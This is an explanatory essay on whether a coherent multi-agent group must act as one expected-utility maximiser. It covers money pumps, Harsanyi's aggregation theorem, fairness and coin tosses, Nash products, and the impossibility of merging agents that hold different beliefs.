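# Irreducible plurality in multi-agent systems: whether a group can be coherent without being one agent

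## What it means for a group to be coherent

A multi-agent system is a group whose members each have their own aims and beliefs, such as a household, a committee, a market, or a set of computer programs that trade with one another. People routinely talk about such groups as if they were single agents, saying that a firm wants a bigger market share or that a committee prefers the cheaper bridge. Decision theory (the study of consistent choice), social choice theory (the study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision) and agent foundations (the younger, mathematical study of what an agent is) all bear on whether this is more than a figure of speech. Some writers hold that a group that chooses consistently enough must in effect be one agent with one set of goals. "Irreducible plurality" means the opposite possibility, that a coherent group can still be several agents.

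Ana and Ben, a hypothetical couple, have to agree on where to live. They rent a flat in town and could move to a cottage on the coast or a house in the hills. Ana likes the coast best, then the hills, then town. Ben likes the hills best, then town, then the coast. Each has a veto, so they move only if both agree.

The couple clearly prefers the hills to town. Ana and Ben both do, and they would trade the flat for the house if someone offered. Their joint choices satisfy the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. Whether the couple has a preference between town and the coast is harder to say. If they live in town, Ben blocks a move to the coast, and if they live on the coast, Ana blocks a move to town. Someone who watched only their moves could not tell which of the two places the couple likes better.

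### Utility functions and the four axioms

Decision theory has an exact account of what it means for a single person to want something. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If only the order of the numbers matters, 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300. To measure how much more the agent likes one outcome than another, theorists use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holiday destinations, but it also works for homes. Ana's worst option, town, gets the number 0, and her best, the coast, gets 1. The number for the hills depends on which gamble between town and the coast she finds exactly as good as getting the hills for certain. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of the coast and a 1/4 chance of town, the hills get 3/4, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

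That weighted average is the gamble's expected utility. In general, a lottery that yields outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the expected utility p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ). An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit such a formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them as exactly tied. Transitivity means that if Ana finds the coast at least as good as the hills, and the hills at least as good as town, she finds the coast at least as good as town. Continuity means that whenever the agent ranks three options as best, middle and worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good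 as the middle one, so no outcome is infinitely better or worse than the rest. Independence means that when two gambles share a part, that part doesn't affect which gamble the agent prefers. For example, if Ana prefers the coast to the hills, she also prefers a coin toss between the coast and some third place to a coin toss between the hills and that same third place.

The usual defence of these axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher, opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a professor who has three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B for the prestige and B to C for the same reason, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay has become large. The professor holds A, and a corrupt dean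 offers three swaps:

1. A for C, for $20. The professor prefers C and pays.
2. C for B, for $20. The professor prefers B and pays.
3. B for A, for $20. The professor prefers A and pays.

The professor is back with contract A and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. This is a money pump.

An obvious reply is that a professor who knew what was coming would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers so that foresight leads to the loss. The dean now starts by offering to settle on A at once for a small fee. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses that too, C. A professor who refuses everything keeps A for free. But this professor would take C at the last offer, because C is better than A by the professor's own ranking. Foreseeing that, the professor would take B at the second offer, because B is better than C. Foreseeing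 that in turn, the professor would pay the fee at the first offer, because A is better than B even with a small fee attached.

Gustafsson finds pumps of this kind persuasive for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity finds only something close to a pump. Even so, completeness, the axiom that Ana and Ben break, is the one many philosophers are most willing to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to the age of sixty.

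### Three standards of coherence

The weakest standard for a group is non-exploitability, which means that its own choices cannot lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. The couple meets this standard because either partner can keep the starting position by vetoing every offer, so neither will go along with a series that leaves them worse off than where they started, with or without foresight. This requires only that neither Ana's nor Ben's own preferences contain a cycle like the professor's.

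A stricter standard is that the group takes sure gains, meaning it never passes up an available plan that every member prefers. The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares illustrates this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets and optimization* (2023) with a trader who refuses to give one mushroom for one pepper, or one pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can pump money out of such a trader, but making both trades would have left the trader with one more mushroom and the same number of peppers.

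The couple fails here. Suppose the owner of the house in the hills would not swap it for the flat in town but would swap it for the cottage on the coast, and the cottage's owner would accept the flat. Ana and Ben could then move from town to the coast and from there to the hills, which they both prefer to town. But the coast is Ana's favourite, so once there she would veto the second swap. Ben can see this and vetoes the first, so they stay in town.

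One could object that the plan was never available, because Ben could not hold Ana to the second step. Gustafsson considers the same objection for a single agent, who cannot force a future self to stick to a plan. He answers that the agent's cyclic preferences make the plan unavailable, so those preferences are still at fault. That answer does not apply to the couple, because neither partner has a faulty ranking. The problem lies in the relation between them, and a promise that Ana could not break would recover the gain. The choice of standard therefore involves a view about trust. A theorist who counts every plan that the members could carry out together will judge more groups incoherent than one who counts only plans that the members can rely on each other to finish.

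The strongest standard is that the group can be represented as one agent, meaning that all its choices fit a single expected utility maximiser. The couple fails this standard too. They will not exchange town for the coast or the coast for town, so any utility function for the couple would have to give the two places the same utility. They will not exchange the coast for the hills or the hills for the coast either, so all three places would need the same utility. But the couple prefers the hills to town, so no such function exists. John Wentworth and David Lorell use this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with two people who are choosing a pizza and each have a veto.

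The proof depends on the difference between a tie and a gap. If the couple were merely indifferent between town and the coast, taking fifty dollars a month off the cottage's rent would be enough to make them move. But Ben will not move for fifty dollars. Gustafsson calls a comparison a preferential gap when small improvements to either option don't settle it, and preferences that contain such gaps are incomplete. Gaps can be dangerous for a single agent who treats them as permission to choose either way. Such an agent might leave a flat in town for the coast, then move back to the same flat at a higher rent. The veto rule protects the couple from this because it resolves every gap in favour of staying put. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth formally modelled committees that work like this.

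A defender of the single agent can still try to keep the utility function by redescribing the outcomes. If "the coast, having started from the coast" and "the coast, having started from town" count as different outcomes, the couple's choices no longer conflict. But any behaviour can be made consistent this way. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a given agent would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour maximises some function of this kind. The strongest standard therefore rules something out only once someone has fixed what counts as an outcome, and people disagree about how to do that for groups. In his dialogue, Soares argues that a market which looks inconsistent over total quantities of goods may be consistent over who owns what.

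Writers often run the three standards together. The 2026 essay describes a common argument in AI safety that useful AI systems will not be exploitable and will therefore maximise a utility function. This argument jumps from the weakest standard to the strongest. Soares concedes having sometimes used "you can't pump money out of it" as shorthand for a larger cluster of conditions. Petersen (2023) keeps the standards apart in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of theorems about single agents with gaps in their preferences. Petersen's "unexploitable" agents have preferences that never force them into a sure loss. The "opportunistic" ones also never accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain when their preferences leave them free to choose. These terms correspond closely to the weakest and middle standards.

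### What "the whole" can mean

People who ask whether a group is really one agent may have quite different candidates for the one agent in mind.

The one agent that a group can be represented as could be a member of the group. In social choice theory, a dictator is a member whose preferences are always the group's preferences. If Ana decided every move, the couple could be represented as one agent, Ana. But neither partner is a dictator, since Ana cannot get the couple from town to the coast and Ben cannot get it back.

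The one agent could be a merged agent, with one utility function and one set of beliefs, that someone constructs from the members to stand in for all of them. Economists call this a "representative agent", and Soares calls it a "superagent". The natural way to construct one is to add up the members' utilities. Suppose Ben's utilities are 1 for the hills, 0 for the coast and 1/2 for town.

| | Town | Hills | Coast |
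|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Sum, with Ana's numbers multiplied by ten | 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 |

The plain sum ranks the hills first, the coast second and town last, which is neither Ana's order nor Ben's, so a merged agent need not have the same preferences as any member. But the last row represents Ana's preferences just as well as the first version did, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. With that row in the sum, the coast comes first and the merged agent has Ana's ranking of the three homes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can agree on every choice, gambles included, while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad. Preferences alone do not determine how much one person's utility counts against another's. Whoever builds a merged agent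 has to decide that on some other basis, such as a view about what is fair.

The one agent could also stand outside the group. A sovereign is a central authority that decides for the members or enforces their agreements. The classic example is the ruler whom the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people needed in order to rely on each other's promises. An authority that assigned Ana and Ben a home would put its own preferences in place of theirs, but a court that only held Ana to a promise to move on from the coast would get them to the hills without changing either of their rankings.

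A group is irreducibly plural if it meets a stated standard of coherence but no single utility function or member represents the whole group. The term has no settled definition in the literature, and whether a given group qualifies depends on which standard is used and what counts as the whole. A group can be irreducibly plural under a sovereign that only enforces agreements, so whether it needs such a sovereign is a separate question.

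Ana and Ben already count as coherent without being one agent by the weakest standard. No group could do so by the strongest, because a group that is representable as one agent has a single utility function by definition. The dispute is about the middle standard, and whether a group can take every sure gain open to it and still have no utility function of its own. Wentworth and Lorell think that pursuing sure gains pushes the members into contracts that turn them into a single utility maximiser. Petersen argues that an agent can take its sure gains and still have gaps in its preferences, but the agent in those theorems is one chooser following one rule, while Ana and Ben are two people who would first have to trust each other.

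## The argument that a rational group must have one utility function

The best-known argument that a group like Ana and Ben should have a utility function of its own comes from welfare economics. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a few modest-looking premises force a group's preferences into one particular form. In the version that writers now usually discuss, there are four:

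1. Each member is an expected utility maximiser.
2. The group is an expected utility maximiser too, so its preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.
3. The group satisfies the Pareto condition for lotteries as well as for certain outcomes, and in a slightly stronger form than before. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.
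4. Everyone uses the same probabilities. Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds, and the theorem breaks down when members hold different beliefs, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, recall.

If all four premises hold, the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with a positive weight for every member. This sum follows from the premises, although none of them involves adding members' utilities.

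### How the proof works

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than arithmetic. Its example divides fruit between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 to Ana and a strawberry 0.8 to Ben. On the group's scale, a banana for each is 1 and a coconut for each is 0. The task is to find the group's value for the outcome in which Ana gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry.

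1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana the apple and Ben the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ana the apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben the strawberry. Ana has a half chance of an apple in both tosses and Ben has a half chance of a strawberry in both, so neither of them minds which toss they face. By the Pareto condition, the group doesn't mind either.
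2. The group maximises expected utility, so each toss is worth the average of its two results. Since two coconuts are worth 0, the apple and the strawberry together must be worth as much as the apple with a coconut for Ben plus the strawberry with a coconut for Ana.
3. If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ana has a stake, and the group must rank the options as she does. She finds an apple exactly as good as a half chance of a banana. So for the group, an apple for Ana is worth half as much as a banana for Ana. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Ben is worth 0.8 times as much as a banana for Ben.
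4. Suppose the group puts a banana for Ana alone at 0.4 and a banana for Ben alone at 0.6. (The two numbers have to add up to 1, because bananas for both are worth 1.) Then the apple and the strawberry together are worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

The 0.4 and the 0.6 are the weights, which the premises leave open.

This proof assumes that each person can be given fruit separately, but a couple who share a home must live in the same place. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof also assumed, without stating it, that members' outcomes can be freely recombined, but that the theorem holds without this assumption. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a proof that covers shared outcomes. It treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the group's list were not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant, some small shift of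 probability between outcomes would change the group's expected utility without changing any member's. The Pareto condition rules this out, because it requires the group to be indifferent whenever every member is.

Harsanyi welcomed that consequence and wanted to keep out what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". Hänni is less sure that it holds for every whole, and suggests that a human mind may have preferences that none of its parts hold. Harsanyi's 1955 version of the Pareto condition only required the group to be indifferent when every member was, so a group that tried to minimize the sum of its members' utilities would satisfy it. He acknowledged that ruling out negative weights requires another postulate.

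With the utilities that Ana and Ben had for their three homes, any positive weights put the hills above town. The coast comes first if Ben's weight is less than a quarter of Ana's. The hills come first if it is more than a quarter, and the coast falls below town if it is more than twice Ana's. The three possible rankings therefore include Ana's own and Ben's own. The theorem excludes the couple's actual condition, in which they have no joint ranking of town and the coast, but only because the second premise already requires complete preferences. Harsanyi could assume this because by "social" preferences he meant one person's judgements about what is good for society. Ana and Ben are two people, so they need a separate reason to form a joint ranking.

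### Why efficient members should merge

A geometric argument gives such a reason. It derives the weighted sum from the middle standard, that a group should take its sure gains, and does not assume that the group has complete preferences.

Each home is a point on a graph, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Town is at (0, 0.5), the hills at (0.75, 1) and the coast at (1, 0). The couple could also draw lots. A lottery between two homes lies on the straight line between their points, and lotteries among all three fill the triangle. The Pareto frontier, where neither partner can gain unless the other loses, is the edge from the hills to the coast. Town is not on it because both partners prefer the hills.

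The triangle is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries make any such set of options convex. Through each point on the boundary of a convex shape, one can draw a straight line that has the whole shape on one side. On the frontier this line slopes downwards, and all the points along it have the same weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities. The points where the line touches the shape therefore have the highest weighted sum available. On the edge between the hills and the coast, the weights are four for Ana to one for Ben. The hills score 4 × 0.75 + 1 = 4, the coast scores 4 × 1 + 0 = 4, and town scores 0.5.

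So every efficient agreement is one that some merged agent would be willing to choose. The argument is popular in discussions of AI systems that might combine into one. Two systems negotiating a merger would reject any design that left them short of the frontier, because another design would be better for both. They may bargain over which point on the frontier to choose, but a single agent that gave the right weight to each system's utility function could pursue any point they settled on.

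A group wastes possible gains if it changes its members' weights from one choice to the next. This matters because a sceptic could object that one efficient agreement doesn't amount to a utility function, since the group might use different weights next time. Suppose Ana counts for twice as much as Ben when the couple choose a home, and half as much when they choose a holiday. With the home they choose, giving Ana one more unit of utility would mean Ben loses two. With the holiday, giving Ben one more unit would mean Ana loses two. If small adjustments are possible, Ana can give up one unit on the home so that Ben gains two, and Ben can give up one on the holiday so that Ana gains two. Both end up one unit better off. Members who settle all their future choices in one agreement, and miss no such gains, will use the same weights everywhere, which is what it means for the group to have one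 utility function.

The argument depends on the members agreeing on the odds and keeping to what they have agreed. If they do, the argument is hard to fault, and the remaining doubts are about whether the members would want the merged agent.

### Dividing a cake

Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about how much cake they get, and their utilities are linear in cake, so the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive would make it give everything to one of them.

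None of these looks like a deal two people would sign. Ana and Ben might want the merged agent to value a fair division, but a weighted sum of their utilities gives fairness no weight unless one of them already cares about it. The problem is worse when goals are all or nothing. Imagine one AI system wants at least 60% of the reachable universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% made into staples. An equally weighted merged agent would put everything into whichever goal had the slightly better chance of success. If both systems could work out in advance which goal that was, the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. They could toss a coin first and then build an agent with the winner's goal, but the loser would have a reason to back out. Whether members could trust each other to honor the result is a separate problem.

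Defenders of the merged agent reply that its indifference is useful. Suppose Ana eats only lemon cake and Ben only chocolate, and they have $60 to spend. One flavour will cost $4 a cake and the other $6, and each is equally likely to be the cheap one. If they insist on equal numbers, they get six cakes each. An equally weighted merged agent spends all the money on fifteen cakes of the cheap flavour. Before the prices are known, each person has an even chance of getting fifteen cakes or none, which averages 7.5. If their utilities are linear, both prefer this to a certain six, so they would choose the merged agent in advance. If lemon were always cheaper, Ben would get nothing under equal weights and would hold out for a larger weight before agreeing.

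The reply works only if Ana's and Ben's utilities are linear in cake, and people who recoil from the example are probably imagining that they aren't. For most people, each extra cake is worth less than the one before. If the utility of a number of cakes is its square root, ten cakes for Ana and none for Ben give a total utility of about 3.16, while five each give about 4.47, so the merged agent shares the cake equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem ties a group's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk. The merged agent gives everything to one person only if its members would stake all their cake on an even chance of doubling it. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such utilities may not measure well-being, so adding them up need not be utilitarianism. His objection matters for ethics, but the group has one utility function whether or not he is right.

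### The coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) attacked the premise that a group must satisfy independence. In his example, retold by Epstein and Segal (1992) in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good, and two people, whom we can again call Ana and Ben, have equal claims to it. The government could give the good to Ana outright or toss a coin.

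The government is indifferent about who gets the good. By independence, it must also be indifferent between the toss and giving the good to Ana outright, because replacing "Ana gets it" with the equally good "Ben gets it" on one side of the coin cannot make a difference. The sum of utilities is 1 in every case. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance.

Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because lots guard against partiality. A merged agent could accept that reason, since biased crews make worse choices. Diamond's objection needs the stronger claim that a coin toss is better even when it changes only people's chances.

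Harsanyi denied in 1975 that lotteries make things fairer. He added that even if they did, everyone has already been through one, "the great biological lottery" of birth and circumstance. If an official lottery were fairer than nature's, there would be a case for reassigning everyone's genes at random, which hardly anyone would call an improvement. Epstein and Segal agree that it would not be one. They still recommend a coin toss, but only between options that the group still finds equally good, and an earlier toss by nature may have settled the matter. However, they leave open the point from which fairness should be judged. Someone who judges it from before birth will count nature's draw as the fair toss, while someone who judges it from today may want another.

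Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, keeps independence and treats fairness as part of the outcomes. A mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children. She doesn't mind which of them goes, but she may prefer to toss a coin in front of them rather than in another room, where the result would look arbitrary to them. The chances are the same either way, so she must care about the procedure. Karni therefore lets each person's utility depend on the procedure. If a procedure that gives Ana the good with probability p is worth √p to her and √(1 − p) to Ben, then the utilities add up to 1 for an outright gift to either and about 1.41 for a fair toss, so the group prefers the toss while still maximising a sum.

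Redescription of this kind can make any behaviour consistent, but Karni limits it to features that the members care about. Because of this limit, Karni's group has no reason to toss a coin if Ana and Ben each want the good and don't care about fairness. Anyone who thinks the group should still toss one has to put fairness into the group's own preferences and give up independence.

### Multiplying instead of adding

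Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition and replace independence with two weaker requirements. First, when the group finds two options equally good but its members disagree about them, a fair coin toss between them must be strictly better than either. Second, when two options are equally good, a lottery that gives the first a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance must be exactly as good as the lottery with those chances swapped. They prove that the group then maximises a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two people with expected utilities a and b, one example is k(a² + b²) + 2ab, where k lies between 0 and 1. As k approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of the plain sum, a + b. At k = 0, it is the ranking by the product, ab.

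In a series of essays, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, also rejects independence and favours multiplication. Economists call the result the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who applied it to bargaining. *Unpacking geometric rationality* rebuilds the essays' ideas from small pieces.

| | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
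| Give the good to Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give the good to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The product rule strictly prefers the toss, by 0.25 to 0. It also avoids a weakness of the plain sum, since multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten and doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking depends on where each scale has its zero. Nash put the zero at what each side gets without a deal, which for Ana and Ben is the flat in town. With the zeros set there, moving to the hills scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, more than any lottery between the hills and the coast.

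The difficulty comes after the toss. Suppose Ana wins. If the group now applies the rule afresh, giving her the good scores 0 and another toss scores 0.25, so the group tosses again. The same happens after every toss, so neither Ana nor Ben ever gets the good. Someone who charged them a cent per toss could eventually take all their money.

Epstein and Segal reply that a group should not forget the toss it has already made. Ben had a fair chance and lost, so his claim is no longer equal to Ana's. When the group compares its options, it still counts Ben's original 0.5 chance of winning. If it gives the good to Ana as planned, each of them has an overall expected utility of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. If it plans to toss again whenever Ana wins, her overall chance falls to 0.25 and Ben's rises to 0.75, so the product is only 0.1875. A group that takes the first toss into account therefore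 prefers not to toss again.

Garrabrant defends the same kind of commitment with a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice would rather move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

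Without the possibility of California, Boston would score 3 and Atlanta 2. With an 80% chance of California, the plan that falls back on Atlanta scores 1.2 × 8.2 = 9.84, and the plan that falls back on Boston scores 1 × 8.6 = 8.6. Because Bob does so well if the offer comes, the couple follow Alice's preference if it doesn't. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses their ranking.

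It also seems to invite exploitation. Once the offer has fallen through, someone could charge the couple a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, and they would have paid for a city they could have planned on for free. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse to switch, because they made their plan with both possibilities in mind and Bob's chance of California still counts in Alice's favour. He also assumes that no payment could make up for a decision this large. Otherwise, one could object that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might suit them both better.

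The commitment that protects the product rule also makes the couple act more like one merged agent. A weighted sum ranks Atlanta above Boston if Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, and Boston above Atlanta if it is less. The couple therefore use different weights depending on whether California was ever a possibility, and no single utility function over the three cities fits both cases. But if they had made one agreement early enough to cover both cases, the argument about homes and holidays would apply, and an efficient plan would use the same weights in each. Garrabrant holds that the couple should even honour agreements they would have made if they had thought about the matter sooner. The earlier the agreements they honour in this way, the more their choices look like those of one agent whose weights were fixed at the start and who breaks ties by tossing a coin.

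## Why groups with different beliefs resist merging

Members who agree on the odds and take every available mutual gain will use the same weights on their utilities in every choice. Members who disagree about the odds can gain by betting against each other, and fixed weights rule out such bets. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90% and Ben thinks it is 10%. They have one cake, and each person's utility is linear in their own share of it. They agree that Ana gets the cake if it rains and Ben gets it if it stays dry. By their own forecasts, each expects 0.9 of a cake.

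| Plan | Ana expects | Ben expects | Total for a merged agent with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the cake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben gets the cake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rain bet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Ana and Ben eat one whole cake between them whether or not it rains, so their total is 1 whatever the merged agent believes about rain. The merged agent is therefore indifferent between the bet and an equal split, though both members much prefer the bet. If arranging the bet used up a tenth of the cake, Ana and Ben would each still expect 0.81 of a cake and want to go ahead, but the merged agent would prefer the split. A merged agent with unequal weights would give the whole cake to the member with the larger weight, so no fixed weights make the rain bet better than every other plan.

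Unequal weights also fail to respect what both members want. Suppose Ana's weight is twice Ben's, and both already have some cakes. Under one possible deal, if it rains, Ana gains one cake and Ben loses two, and if it stays dry, Ana loses one and Ben gains two. Ana expects to gain 0.8 of a cake and Ben expects to gain 1.6. But the merged agent counts one cake for Ana as equal to two for Ben, so it values the deal at zero whether or not it rains. A deal with different amounts creates the same problem for any other weights.

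### Why the merged agent has to be Ana or Ben

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied general procedures for combining members' beliefs and values into those of a group. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. The group also had to hold any belief that all its members shared, and its decisions had to lie on the Pareto frontier. They proved that the only procedures meeting these conditions are dictatorial for beliefs, meaning that the group always adopts the probabilities of one particular member.

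Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a similar result holds even if the group doesn't have to treat beliefs and values separately. They required only one acceptable ranking for one given pair of people, not a general procedure. In their theorem, two expected utility maximisers have different probabilities and different utility functions, but rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. A plan assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world, such as rain or dry weather, and an outcome has the same utility in every state. If a third expected utility maximiser strictly prefers one plan to another whenever both people do, its ranking of plans is identical to that of one of the two people.

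The stronger Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem excludes even these two rankings. A group that copied Ana would fail it, because the group would be indifferent whenever she was, even if Ben strictly preferred one option.

The theorem holds because, when members' beliefs differ, the rate at which the group trades one member's utility against another's depends on the weather. Harsanyi's reasoning extends from lotteries to plans, so a group that satisfies the Pareto condition must value each plan at αV₁ + βV₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the plan's expected utilities for Ana and Ben, each by their own probabilities, and neither α nor β is negative. Ana gives rain a 90% chance and Ben gives it 10%, so in rain a unit of Ana's utility counts for 0.9α and a unit of Ben's for 0.1β, a ratio of 9α to β. In dry weather, the ratio is α to 9β. But a merged agent with the utility function au₁ + bu₂ must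 use the ratio a to b in all weathers, because its probability of rain multiplies both terms alike. The ratios for rain and dry weather can match only if α or β is zero. If β is zero, the group must rank plans as Ana does, so the merged agent has her utility function and her 90% probability of rain.

This is the hardest case for the view that a coherent group must be one agent. If Ana and Ben agreed on the odds, they could choose among many merged agents that gave some weight to each of them. Because they disagree about both the odds and the value of the outcomes, the pair can respect its unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility only by adopting the beliefs and preferences of one member alone. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a similar theorem for groups of any size. The weaker Pareto condition leads to a dictator over the group's probabilities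 or utilities, and the stronger one leads to a contradiction.

Even a small disagreement is enough to make a bet attractive to both sides. Suppose Ana puts the chance of rain at 60% and Ben puts it at 58%. Both think rain is more likely than not, so Ben wouldn't want to bet against it at even odds. But they could add a roulette wheel that they agree has an 85% chance of stopping on a winning number. Ana gives "rain and a winning number" a probability of 51%, and Ben gives it 49.3%, so at even odds Ana would bet on it and Ben would bet against it.

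Ana and Ben might try to settle their disagreement before they merge. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities, update them correctly and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. If Ana and Ben compare forecasts thoroughly and remain at 90% and 10%, they must have started with different probabilities or made a mistake in updating. The axioms of expected utility don't require people to start with the same probabilities, so the theorem about merging still applies to people who are perfectly rational in that sense.

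### Letting the weights follow the forecasts

Efficient plans for people with different beliefs do exist. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what they look like for two people who build a machine to act for them. After the machine has observed something, it should choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observation) × E₁(u₁) + w₂ × P₂(observation) × E₂(u₂).

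The w's are the starting weights, the P's are the probabilities each person gave the observation in advance, and the E's are expected utilities under each person's updated beliefs. With equal starting weights, Ana's weight after rain is nine times Ben's, since she gave rain a probability of 0.9 and he gave it 0.1. After a dry day, Ben's weight is nine times Ana's. If they have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

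Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between its two owners. One owner is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show a red cake, and the other is 90% sure that they will show a green one. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and nothing at 0. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each owner has an expected utility of 27. A robot that gives fixed weights to the owners' utilities gives the whole cake to one owner if that owner's weight is more than twice the other's, and otherwise splits it. A split is worth only 20 to each owner, so both would prefer the robot that settles the bet to one that splits the cake.

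The shifts in weight compound. If Ana and Ben make the same forecasts every day, two days of rain give Ana 81 times Ben's weight, and ten give her about 3.5 billion times his weight. Ben agreed to this because he expected dry weather, but by then his wishes barely affect what the machine does. The arrangement is efficient according to the beliefs they held at the start, and it works only if Ben can't back out.

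Whether such a machine is one agent depends on how we describe it. Critch shows that every efficient policy is also the best policy for a single agent in an imaginary world that begins with a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the world works as Ana believes and her utility function is the right one to pursue, and if it lands the other way, the same is true of Ben. The agent never sees the coin, but each rainy day makes it more confident that the coin favoured Ana. The coin is a fiction, as Critch acknowledges, and it has the odd effect of making a question about values depend on the weather.

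The same result is possible without the coin if outcomes can have different utilities in different states. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 50% likely, and values a cake for Ana at 9 in rain and 1 in dry weather, and a cake for Ben at 1 in rain and 9 in dry weather. It values the rain bet at 9 and every other plan in the table at 5. But neither Ana nor Ben likes cake more in one kind of weather than another, so Karni's limit on redescription, which allows only features that the members care about, would rule this utility function out.

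This solution also makes it impossible to tell the agent's beliefs from its values. An agent that gave rain a lower probability but cared proportionately more about what happens in rain would make the same choices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane returned to the problem in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), where they let utilities vary with the state but required them to remain identifiable. They found that a compromise satisfying the Pareto condition exists only under very restrictive conditions.

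If Ana, Ben and the merged agent all knew that the chance of rain was exactly half, Ana and Ben would agree on the odds, so the Pareto condition would require the merged agent to use the same weights in rain and in dry weather. If the merged agent's values stay the same when it goes back to its own forecast, its weights are still the same in both kinds of weather, so it cannot prefer the rain bet to every other plan.

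### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Another response is that the merged agent is right to turn the bet down. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. For each, winning is worth 1, no duel is worth 0 and losing is worth −5, so a duel makes sense only to someone who thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more. They both want the duel only because they disagree about both who will win and who should. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity.

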